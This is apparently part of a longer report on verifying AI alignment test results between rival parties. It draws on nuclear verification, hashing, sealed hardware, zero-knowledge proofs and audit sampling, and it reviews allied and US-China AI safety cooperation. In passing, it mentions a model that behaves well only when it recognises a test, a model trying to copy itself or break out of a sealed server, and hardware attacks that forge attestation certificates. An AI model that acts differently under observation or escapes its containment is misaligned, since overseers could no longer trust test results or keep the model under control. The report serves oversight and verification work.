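Philippe and colleagues tried the method on arrangements of two-inch aluminium and steel cubes under a cover. They used seven detectors, added up ten runs and aimed for 1,191 bubbles in each. The matching arrangement gave a flat image. They easily detected a left-right swap, an extra steel cube and a missing one, but replacing one steel cube with aluminium was harder to detect. A matching item would produce a difference that large about 1.3% of the time, so they recommended a stricter criterion or more tests for such small changes.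 The experiments used one angle, one energy and no nuclear material.

Later experiments used other forms of radiation imaging. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* describes a 2019 test that is sensitive to an object's isotopes as well as its shape. *Demonstration and Concept of Operations for a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Passive Imaging Measurement* (Sweany, Marleau and colleagues, 2025) reports twenty laboratory trials of a system that images the neutrons an object itself emits. On items that should fail, the system raised alarms about as often as the team's models predicted.

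The main weakness is in authenticating the reference item, not in the physics. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues point out in *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* (2015) that the test shows only that the inspected items match the reference. If the reference is an empty container, a row of empty containers will pass. The inspector needs some other reason to believe that the reference is a warhead, such as having seen it come off a missile.

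They also noticed a difference between arms control and cryptography. In a classic zero-knowledge proof, Bob is convinced but cannot convince anyone else, because he could have made up the whole exchange. In arms control, other countries want to know that the host and the inspector are not colluding. Readers of an alignment paper would want the same assurance about a company and its testers.

### Fixing the evidence in advance with fingerprints

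The simplest AI counterpart is a cryptographic fingerprint, or hash. A standard formula such as SHA-256 turns any file, from a single word to a set of model weights, into a 256-bit string. Changing one letter of the file produces a very different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash.

Before testing a model, researchers can publish the fingerprint of their test questions. When they release the questions later, anyone can recalculate the fingerprint and see that the researchers did not swap out awkward questions after seeing the results. A company can also publish the fingerprint of a model's weights and later show an auditor that it still has the same model.

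Fingerprints need some care:

- If the file is short or easy to guess, outsiders can try every possibility. Someone who publishes the fingerprint of a score between 0 and 100 has hidden nothing, because a computer can calculate all 101 fingerprints at once. Adding a long random string to the file first solves this.
- A single fingerprint of 500 questions can be checked only by revealing them all. If the researchers combine the fingerprints of the questions in pairs, then combine the results in pairs until one remains, they can reveal one question and prove that it belongs to the set with just nine further fingerprints.
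- A dishonest company could publish the fingerprints of ten different models and later mention only the one that did best. Readers need to know how many fingerprints it published, and why.
- Saving the same model in a slightly different number format changes its fingerprint, even if its answers hardly change.

A fingerprint also cannot show which model is answering questions over the internet. For that, outsiders need evidence about the computation itself.

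### Running a test inside sealed hardware

Some processors can run a program in a sealed area called a trusted execution environment. The chip encrypts everything in the area's memory, so even the computer's owner cannot read it. The chip also calculates a fingerprint of the program and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. Anyone can check the signature and see which program ran. If the program records the fingerprint of the model it loads, the signature covers the model too.

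This works much like an information barrier. The company supplies its weights and the testers supply their questions, both encrypted. The agreed program runs the test and releases the results, and neither side sees the other's secret. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that ran standard benchmarks on Meta's Llama 3.1.

Running a model on a sealed processor slows it slightly. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek and colleagues (2025) ran Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on sealed Intel processors. Throughput fell by less than 10%, and users waited up to 20% longer. On Nvidia's H100 chips, the loss was 4% to 8%, and it shrank when the chip handled more text at once.

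The security is less impressive. In autumn 2025, researchers published several attacks that use a small device placed between a computer's memory and its circuit board. Battering RAM cost about $50 and defeated the protection on Intel and AMD server processors. TEE.fail cost less than $1,000 and worked on the newer DDR5 memory. It extracted the secret keys that sign the certificates, which made it possible to forge certificates for programs that had never run in a sealed area. It could also undermine the protection on Nvidia's AI chips, because that protection depends on the processor beside them.

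Intel and AMD replied that their products were not designed to resist attackers with physical access. That answer is reasonable for a customer who rents a computer in a guarded data centre and mainly fears hackers, but not for an alignment test, where the company under test usually owns the computer and can open it at any time. A certificate from such a machine is convincing only if someone else has also been watching it.

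### Proving a computation mathematically

Cryptographers can now prove mathematically that a published answer came from a model with a given fingerprint, without revealing the weights. The proof does not depend on the hardware. Like the warhead test, it combines random challenges with hidden values.

A small example, similar to one in Marleau and colleagues, shows how this is possible. Alice says she knows a number whose square leaves a remainder of 23 when divided by 77, but she does not want to reveal it. (The number is 10, since 10² = 77 + 23.)

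1. She picks a random number, say 13, and works out two remainders. The remainder of 13² is 15, and the remainder of 23 × 15 is 37. She sends Bob 15 and 37.
2. Bob checks that 23 × 15 does leave 37, then picks one of the two numbers and asks for its square root.
3. If he picks 15, she sends 13. If he picks 37, she sends 53, the remainder of 10 × 13.
4. Bob squares her answer to check it.

Neither answer alone tells Bob anything about the 10, because Alice chose the 13 at random. But if she did not know the 10, she could prepare for only one of his two requests and would fail half the time. A cheat would have less than one chance in a million of passing 20 rounds, each with a new random number. Bob could find the root himself with a number as small as 77, but this is practically impossible with a number hundreds of digits long.

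Proofs about AI models apply such techniques to billions of multiplications. They also replace Bob's choices with the output of a hash function, which Alice cannot control. Anyone can then check the finished proof, so it can convince readers who suspect that the company and its testers are colluding.

These proofs are slow to produce. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) took up to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, though the proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes. *zkGPT* (2025) took under 25 seconds for GPT-2, a 2019 model about a hundred times smaller. At 15 minutes each, 1,000 answers would take 250 hours to prove. If proving time grew in proportion to model size, the same number of answers from a model a hundred times larger than the one in *zkLLM* would take almost three years on the same equipment.

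A cheaper method is to let someone the company trusts run the model again and compare the answers. This is difficult because the same model can answer the same question differently even when its settings allow no random choice. Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab (2025) asked a large Qwen model the same question 1,000 times and got 80 different answers. Tiny rounding differences, which depend on how many other requests the computer is handling, had changed which word the model chose. With software that always does the arithmetic in the same order, all 1,000 answers were identical.

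### How many records to check

Whichever method the checkers use, they can save a great deal of work by checking only a random sample. Suppose that a share f of a large set of records is false. The chance that one randomly chosen record is genuine is 1 − f, and the chance that n of them are all genuine is (1 − f)^n. The chance of catching at least one false record is therefore

1 − (1 − f)^n

To have a 95% chance of catching one, the checkers need the smallest n that brings (1 − f)^n down to 0.05 or less.

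| Share of false records | Records to check |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

As a rule of thumb, n is about 3 divided by f. The size of the set hardly matters if it is large, so 299 records are enough for a set of 10,000 or ten million. For a small set, the checkers need slightly fewer, because each record they check leaves fewer unchecked. If 10 of 1,000 records are false, 258 are enough.

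The company must hand over all the records, or at least their fingerprints, before anyone draws the sample. Otherwise it could make sure only the unchecked records were false. In the warhead test, the inspector chooses the detectors late for the same reason.

If 5% or more of the records were false, checkers who examined 59 of them would probably have noticed, but finding nothing wrong does not show that every record is genuine. The result is reassuring when the records support an average, such as how often a model breaks its rules, because a few false ones would barely change it. It is much less reassuring when a single record matters, such as the only one in which the model tried to copy itself to another computer.

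The checkers also have to expect false alarms. If a genuine record fails its check 1% of the time, perhaps because of rounding, then a sample of 258 genuine records will contain at least one failure 92% of the time. Both sides should agree in advance what happens after a failed check, or an honest company could face an accusation after almost every inspection.

### What a perfect check would still miss

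A company can mislead outsiders with records that are all genuine. Suppose a model breaks its rules in 30% of its answers, and the company secretly runs each of 500 scenarios five times, submitting an answer that follows the rules whenever it gets one. If the runs are independent, the chance that all five break the rules is 0.3^5, or 0.24%. Every record would pass inspection, but the company would submit about one rule-breaking answer instead of 150.

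Checking a sample of the submitted records cannot show whether others were left out, so the two sides have to agree on the list of records beforehand. They can number every question and agree that the model will answer each one once. They should also fix the random numbers that the model uses to choose its words, so that each question has only one valid answer to submit.

A check on the computation also doesn't measure the quality of the test. A sealed computer would have certified that R-Judge's scores were computed correctly, even though a model that called every record unsafe could outscore some real models. And if a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, a certificate will confirm the good result without revealing how the model behaves otherwise.

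It helps to separate the claims that people tend to run together when they say that a model has "passed".

| Claim | What could support it |
|---|---|
| The company used the model it named in advance | A fingerprint of the weights |
| This test ran on that model and gave these answers | Sealed hardware, a mathematical proof or a repeat run |
| The records are complete | A numbered list and fixed random numbers |
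| The test measures what it is supposed to | Public methods, critics and other tests |
| The model behaves the same way outside the test | Comparison with ordinary use |
| The model is aligned | No single test |

Cryptography and hardware can support only the first three claims. The rest are ordinary scientific questions, which people have to debate using evidence from many sources. As with the empty container, a company can prove that a model passed a test even if the test is worthless.

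The distinction also helps the company, which can let outsiders confirm the first three claims without giving up its weights. Keeping the weights secret therefore doesn't justify leaving those claims unproven. Bucknall and colleagues cite the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment as a precedent for this kind of cooperation between rivals, and the rivals then had far more dangerous secrets to protect.

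### Checking the guarded-model records

In the example programme, the company's model answers 500 scenarios in two versions each, which makes 1,000 records. The Chinese institute has no reason to trust an American company's word for them, and the company has no reason to trust any of the institutes with its weights. They could proceed as follows:

1. The company publishes a fingerprint of the weights, together with one of the standing instructions and settings that its customers get.
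2. The institutes publish a fingerprint of the 1,000 questions and another of the program that runs and scores the test. The company reads the program, but not the questions.
3. The next national lottery draw supplies the random numbers for the model's answers.
4. The institutes bring two identical servers with sealed hardware to the company's premises. The company picks one for the test and takes the other apart to look for hidden transmitters.
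5. Before and after the test, the two outside scientists from the review panel open the chosen server and look for devices attached to its memory. In between, both sides seal the case and keep a camera on it.
6. The server runs each question once and sends the same 1,000 numbered records, with a certificate, to all three institutes.
7. A second lottery draw picks 258 records. The outside scientists have these questions run again on another server, which has the same AI chips but a processor from a different manufacturer.

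Opening the case before and after the test directly addresses TEE.fail, because the attack needs a device that a careful person can see. The repeat run protects against a flaw in one manufacturer's processors. If at least 10 of the 1,000 records were forged, the repeat run would have a 95% chance of exposing one, unless the forger had also broken the second machine. If the software always does the arithmetic in the same order, the answers should match word for word. When an answer doesn't match, the scientists run that record twice more and treat it as suspicious only if both new answers differ from the original.

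The company's main fear will be that the test program leaks the model's weights. A simple limit on the program's output makes this impractical. A model with 100 billion parameters takes up about 200 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, while 1,000 answers of 4 kilobytes each total 4 megabytes, or one 50,000th of the model's size. After the test, the company can keep the server's storage drives and let the institutes take the rest of the server. Britain and Norway made a similar exception for the data-processing part of their information barrier.

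This arrangement also solves a problem in the access terms. The institutes could not confirm that the company had deleted their 400 secret scenarios, but a sealed server never shows them to the company. The certificate covers only the model on the server, and customers might be getting a different one, so an outside scientist still needs to run 50 of the scenarios through an ordinary customer account and compare the results. This exposes those 50 to the company, so the institutes should retire them afterwards.

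If the company refuses to put its weights on someone else's server, the institutes could fall back on the fingerprints, the numbered list and a repeat run that the outside scientists watch on the company's own machines. These checks would catch careless errors and crude forgery, but not a company determined to substitute another model. The paper should include that limitation.

If everything works, the programme can report that the model with this fingerprint, under these settings, broke its rules in 2% of the scenarios that resembled tests and 30% of those that resembled ordinary work. Readers in all three countries could check the certificate themselves. If the model instead broke no rules in the 500 ordinary-looking scenarios, the report would need more careful wording, because by the sampling formula the model could still break them in up to 0.6% of such cases. If customers gave it a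 million similar tasks a day, that would be up to 6,000 breaches daily.

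## Joint safety work between governments, allied and rival

Fingerprints and sealed servers let scientists check results without trusting one another, but their governments still have to allow them to work together. Allied governments have tested AI models jointly since 2024. Rival governments have done much less joint work on AI, though American nuclear weapons scientists worked with Russian colleagues for about twenty years and with Chinese colleagues more briefly.

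### Joint tests by allied institutes

In November 2024 an international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test AI models, met for the first time in San Francisco. Its members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. American, British and Singaporean experts had already run a trial joint test on Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They tested its academic knowledge, its command of several languages and its tendency to make up facts that were not in a text.

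Singapore led a larger exercise in early 2025. The institutes tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts about violent and non-violent crime, privacy and intellectual property, along with attempts to trick the models into ignoring their safeguards. People and an AI model graded the answers.

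The safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, and the difference depended on the type of harm. The AI grader's reliability also varied, so a country that relied on it alone could misjudge a model. The institutes recommended adapting translations to the local culture and giving human graders clearer instructions. One institute working alone would have struggled to learn this, because few have staff who can judge answers in both Kiswahili and Korean.

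A third exercise, later in 2025, covered AI agents. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those on hacking. The institutes used tasks from public tests and included some closed models. They focused on how to test agents rather than on ranking the models. The institutes published reports on the methods and lessons of both 2025 exercises.

The United States helped lead the first exercise but was not among the countries named in the next two. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. The new name omits the word "safety" and describes the network's main aim, to develop sound, comparable ways to measure what AI models do.

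Most of this work involved little secret material, so outsiders can repeat much of it. Allies have shared more sensitive work in smaller groups. In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published their findings. Each country had to trust the other with early access to a company's product, and such trust would probably have been much harder to arrange among ten members.

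### A shared fund for alignment research

Governments can also support joint research by pooling their money. The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million. The project's partners included Canadian and Australian government bodies, research charities, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. Grants could reach £1 million, and Amazon offered computing power. By the time OpenAI, Microsoft and others had joined in February 2026, the fund had grown to £27 million and chosen its first 60 projects, in eight countries.

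A fund avoids many of the problems of a joint laboratory. Each team works at its own institution, and the funders don't have to show one another any secrets. But an American team may lose its exemption from export controls if its grant lets a funder block publication.

Some of the fund's backers sell the models that alignment researchers study. Their money is useful, and they have good reason to want the research done, but they should not decide alone which projects to support. A researcher who hopes for another grant might also hesitate to publish something embarrassing about a backer, even if the contract allows it.

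A pooled fund would be much harder to set up with a rival. China and the United States could each pay their own scientists, but neither legislature would readily fund the other country's laboratories.

### Agreeing on a text

Scientists from rival countries have found it easier to write reports together. Governments commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* after a summit in Britain in 2023. More than 100 experts worked on the 2026 edition under the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. They summarised the evidence on what AI can do, what risks it poses and how well safeguards work, but did not recommend policies. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, backed the 2026 edition. The United States had supported the first edition but declined to back this one.

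*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) covers what researchers should study next. It lists more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, up from 11 the year before. They include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and of Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. Government institutes in Britain, Japan and South Korea also took part, as did a Chinese state research academy, but no American government agency appears on the list. Everyone contributed as an individual, so the text does not bind any company or country.

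The 2026 edition lists evaluation awareness, the problem the example programme studies, as a priority. It also has a section on secure evaluation infrastructure, the systems that let outsiders examine a model without risking its theft. Scientists in the United States and China therefore agree that methods like the sealed server deserve more research.

Casper and Mindermann claim that agreeing on research priorities and sharing much of what is learned often "serves every party at little to no competitive cost". This is plausible for definitions and basic methods but too optimistic for some other safety work, as the commercial success of training on human feedback showed. Elsewhere, their report makes an exception for sensitive intellectual property.

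Countries that could not run an experiment together can still agree on a text, because contributing published knowledge doesn't require a licence or opening a laboratory. Shared definitions of an incident or a test also make later results easier to compare. A scientist in Beijing or Washington who wants permission for a joint project can use the text to show officials that respected colleagues at home consider the question important.

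But drafting a text doesn't produce new data. The institutes learned that their AI grader was unreliable only by using it and comparing its marks with people's. Two laboratories that get different numbers also have to find out why, whereas writers who need everyone's agreement may choose vague words where they disagree.

### Sharing nuclear locks

During the Cold War, the United States sometimes helped a rival keep its weapons safe. A permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone without the code from setting off a nuclear weapon. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered such locks for American weapons based in allied countries in Europe, where officials worried that soldiers or a foreign government might seize them.

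The Americans wanted the Soviet Union to have similar locks, since an unauthorised Soviet launch could destroy American cities. They also wanted Moscow to know that American weapons were under control. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, John McNaughton, described the idea behind these simple early locks in a public speech.

Later locks were much harder to share. Engineers built them deep into the weapon, so that trying to bypass the lock would disable the warhead. Explaining to another country how to install one could reveal that country's warhead design to the United States, or teach that country how to defeat American locks.

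In a 2024 study, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding compared four cases in which the United States considered sharing nuclear safety technology.

| Country and period | Technology | What the United States did |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, early 1960s | Simple | Shared the basic idea |
| Russia, from the 1990s | Complex | Helped |
| China, 1990s | Complex | Withheld it |
| Pakistan, around 2000 | Complex | Withheld the most sensitive technology |

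Ding argues that a state can share a simple technology through a speech or a diagram, but sharing a complex one requires experts to work together for a long time. They have to learn what the other side already knows and how to help without revealing secrets. American and Russian scientists had built such a relationship, while American scientists had much weaker ties to colleagues in China and Pakistan.

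Politics could also explain much of this pattern. Russia in the 1990s was poor, fairly friendly and already an expert builder of nuclear weapons, so American help was unlikely to make its bombs better. Four cases are too few to separate these causes. Pakistani officials also feared that an American lock might contain a secret switch for disabling their weapons. An alignment team that accepts safety software from a rival has to worry about the same kind of hidden switch.

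### American and Russian weapons laboratories

After the Soviet Union collapsed, American officials feared that unpaid scientists would sell their knowledge or that thieves would steal bomb material. In February 1992 the directors of two American weapons laboratories, Siegfried Hecker of Los Alamos and John Nuckolls of Livermore, visited the closed Russian cities where their counterparts worked.

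American and Russian scientists began their joint work with physics. In 1993, at Sarov, the Russian counterpart of Los Alamos, they used explosives to create extremely strong magnetic fields. Weapons laboratories in both countries had experience with this technique, and the scientists could discuss the experiments without discussing warheads. They then turned to protecting nuclear material, where a mistake would have been more serious.

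From 1994 the American laboratories signed contracts directly with Russian institutes. A typical project worked like this:

1. Scientists from both countries agreed on a small task, such as installing detectors at the doors of a building that held uranium.
2. The Americans paid for the work and often supplied equipment or training.
3. Russian staff did most of the work, because they knew the building and had permission to enter it.
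4. The Americans paid as the Russians completed each part.
5. If the project went well, the partners applied the same methods at more sensitive sites.

The Americans wanted to see what they had paid for, but Russia would not let them into some buildings. For those buildings, they sometimes accepted photographs, videos or written statements from the Russian staff. These were weaker evidence than a visit, but they revealed less about the site. The partners could accept them partly because they had already worked together at easier sites.

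Over two decades the wider American programme improved security at dozens of Russian sites. The number of thefts this prevented is hard to estimate, because Russia's economy also recovered and Russia tightened its own controls. But Russian scientists learned to keep accurate electronic records of their nuclear material, and both sides learned a great deal about each other's laboratories, which they had previously known only through spies and satellites.

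The programme ended gradually. As Russia grew richer, its officials increasingly disliked receiving American aid and admitting American visitors. A broad agreement on the work expired in 2013 and a narrower one replaced it. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the US Department of Energy suspended many contacts, and late that year Russia told the Americans it would stop most joint nuclear security work in 2015. The scientists' friendships were not enough to keep the programme going once both governments had turned against it.

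### The exchange that ended in 1999

The American laboratories tried something similar with China in the mid-1990s. Scientists discussed how to guard nuclear material, control exports and verify a ban on nuclear tests. In 1998 they demonstrated equipment for protecting and accounting for nuclear material at an institute in Beijing. The exchange was unclassified and much smaller than the Russian one.

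In May 1999 a committee of the House of Representatives, chaired by Christopher Cox, published a report accusing China of stealing design information about America's most advanced nuclear warheads. It also described visits and exchanges between laboratories as opportunities for Chinese spies. The laboratory exchange stopped. NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade earlier that month had already damaged relations, and China had suspended other security talks.

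China had obtained some secret information about American warheads, but how much this helped its weapons programme is disputed. Scholars at Stanford University criticised the Cox report later in 1999 for factual errors and unsupported conclusions. The best-known suspect, the Los Alamos scientist Wen Ho Lee, spent nine months in jail and then pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling secret data. Prosecutors never charged him with passing anything to China, and the judge apologised to him.

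Stopping the exchange recovered no secrets, and the United States lost contacts with the people who guarded China's nuclear material. The two countries took years to rebuild some of that cooperation, and in 2016 they opened a nuclear security training centre in Beijing. The theft and the exchange were separate matters, but the scientists needed evidence to show this. A full record of what each side had handed over would have let members of Congress judge the exchange by what it had revealed, though it would not have satisfied every critic.

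### The US-China dialogue of 2026

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Donald Trump and Xi agreed to start a new round of talks.

The Chinese commerce ministry says the first session of the US-China dialogue on AI took place at September's trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it in New York. The dialogue therefore began among economic officials, and neither government has explained what part scientists will play.

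Xi then visited Washington, and on 26 September the two countries announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which differ slightly. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and called the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese government promised it "in November 2026" and kept the term AI.

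According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that Trump and Xi's next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. He said the two sides expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". This exchange was the part of the plan closest to alignment research.

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November. The main result, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), goes further than the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons. But Bessent first said that people should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, then that no "major military operation" should start without them. Only the first version would clearly cover a drone choosing a target.

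It is much less clear whether the dialogue itself took place that month. Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a Caixin commentary published on 24 November, five days after the summit, still described it as scheduled for November. By early December neither government appeared to have announced a separate session, an exchange of testing methods or a working incident channel. Officials may have met privately or counted their talks in Shenzhen as the session. The only AI decision made public in November was the military one, which Bessent reported in his account of the leaders' meeting.

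Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, but their countries continue to compete. The Commerce Department issued its November rule on remote access to chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

### The case against talking, and the reply

Many American sceptics expect China to use cooperation to steal technology. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes accusations of AI theft as one source of the mistrust between the two countries. Linwei Ding's conviction for stealing Google's secrets showed that the danger is real, but Ding was a company employee, and cancelling a meeting between officials would not have stopped him. An incident alert can be useful without containing model weights or training methods. Exchanging test methods is riskier, since some can also improve a model.

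Sceptics also fear that China would gain more. If American laboratories lead, an exchange of good practice might mostly pass knowledge to China. Bessent himself called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former officials replied in July that talks would show Washington what China was capable of and where it was vulnerable. Beijing could make the same argument about learning from Washington, so it doesn't show that the United States would gain more. The nuclear locks provide a better argument, because the United States benefited when the Soviet Union controlled its weapons properly, even though the Soviet Union benefited too.

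The sceptics' strongest argument is that the talks have little substance. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody has said which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other. Neither country can check the promise about military decisions, because it cannot inspect the software in its rival's weapons. The channel would also be useless if one side refused to answer, as China's defence minister did in February 2023 when the US defence secretary called after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

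Supporters answer that governments have to practise using the channel before they need it. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argue in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 offers some support for this view. It was a text link, and its operators sent test messages every hour, so both sides knew that it worked and that someone was at the other end.

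An AI channel could help in an incident like the attack on Hugging Face. If AI agents in an American laboratory broke into a Chinese company's computers, Chinese officials might reasonably suspect the American government. American officials could use the channel to tell them promptly that nobody had ordered the attack and which computers to disconnect. The Chinese officials might not believe the message, but without it they would have even less reason to think the attack was an accident.

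The two governments could answer much of the criticism by publishing a definition of an incident, naming the offices that will handle alerts, and testing the line regularly. Until they do, the dialogue is a promising plan for joint safety work but has not produced any.

### Comparing the arrangements

| Arrangement | What the partners shared | What they withheld | Who could check | How it ended |
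|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint tests by the institutes' network | Prompts, methods and results, mostly on open-weight models | National security tests | Members, and outsiders with access to the same models and prompts | Continues under a new name |
| Alignment Project | Money and computing power | Funders' own secrets | Readers of the published work | Continues |
| *International AI Safety Report* and Singapore Consensus | Published evidence and expert judgement | Company and state secrets | Anyone who reads the cited research | Both continue, though the United States did not back the report's 2026 edition |
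| Nuclear locks, early 1960s | The basic idea | Warhead designs and codes | The Soviet Union could build its own lock, but could not inspect American ones | Later locks became too complex to share this way |
| US-Russian laboratories | Physics, equipment and security methods | Warhead designs and entry to some buildings | Both countries' scientists, partly through photographs and statements | Both governments cut contacts in 2014 |
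| US-China laboratories | Unclassified methods for guarding material and verifying a test ban | Warhead designs | Scientists who took part | Stopped in 1999 |
| US-China AI dialogue | Official views, and perhaps testing methods later | Nearly all technical details so far | Nobody outside the two governments | Continues, with no separate November session announced |

Allied governments' joint tests are the easiest to check because most used models that anyone could download. Among the rivals, American and Russian scientists did the most practical work, by starting with small tasks in less sensitive places. Political events ended both of the rivals' laboratory programmes.

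### A form for the example programme

The three institutes should work together directly, as the American and Russian laboratories did. A dialogue between governments would tie their research to the dates of summits, and they could not learn from a jointly written text whether models behave differently in tests. Each government should pay its own institute, so that none depends on a rival's money. Before starting, each institute should get a letter from its government confirming that it may do the work.

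They should begin with a joint test like those run by the institutes' network. All three could run the 100 public scenarios on the same open-weight model, in English, Dutch and Mandarin, and have both people and an AI model grade the answers. This stage needs no secret material, and it would show whether the institutes mean the same thing by their terms and grades.

They also need to know how large a difference to expect by chance. Suppose the model breaks its rules in 30% of the ordinary-looking scenarios, and two institutes each run the 100 scenarios once in English. If they use the same methods, the standard error of the difference between their results is at most

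√(2 × 0.3 × 0.7 / 100) = 0.065, or 6.5 percentage points

A gap of up to about 13 points between the institutes' scores could easily be chance. If each institute runs every scenario five times, that limit falls to about 6 points. A gap above the applicable limit would suggest that the institutes had set up the model or graded its answers differently, and they should find the cause before going further.

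In the next stage, one institute could train eight copies of an open-weight model, four with the harmless Celsius and Fahrenheit fault and four with similar training but no fault. The other two institutes would know that four copies were faulty and try to find them. Someone guessing at random would have a 1 in 70 chance of naming all four correctly. The institutes could then take turns training the copies.

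They should approach the guarded model with the sealed server only after these two stages. By then the company would have evidence that the partners could work carefully, and the partners would have tested their procedure. They should publish each stage's results before beginning the next, so that if a government stops the project in its second year, the first year's work would still be public.

The institutes should also keep a shared log of every visit and of every file and piece of equipment they exchange, with a copy for each government. If someone later accuses one of the partners of theft, investigators can see what it received through the programme. The log should include fingerprints of the 400 secret scenarios but not their contents.

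Finally, they need a rule for urgent findings. For example, if the guarded model tried to break out of the sealed server, the institutes should tell the company and all three governments on the same day, before the paper goes to the review panel. Washington and Beijing could then use their incident channel if it is working by then. The Dutch government is not part of that channel, so its institute would have to inform it directly.
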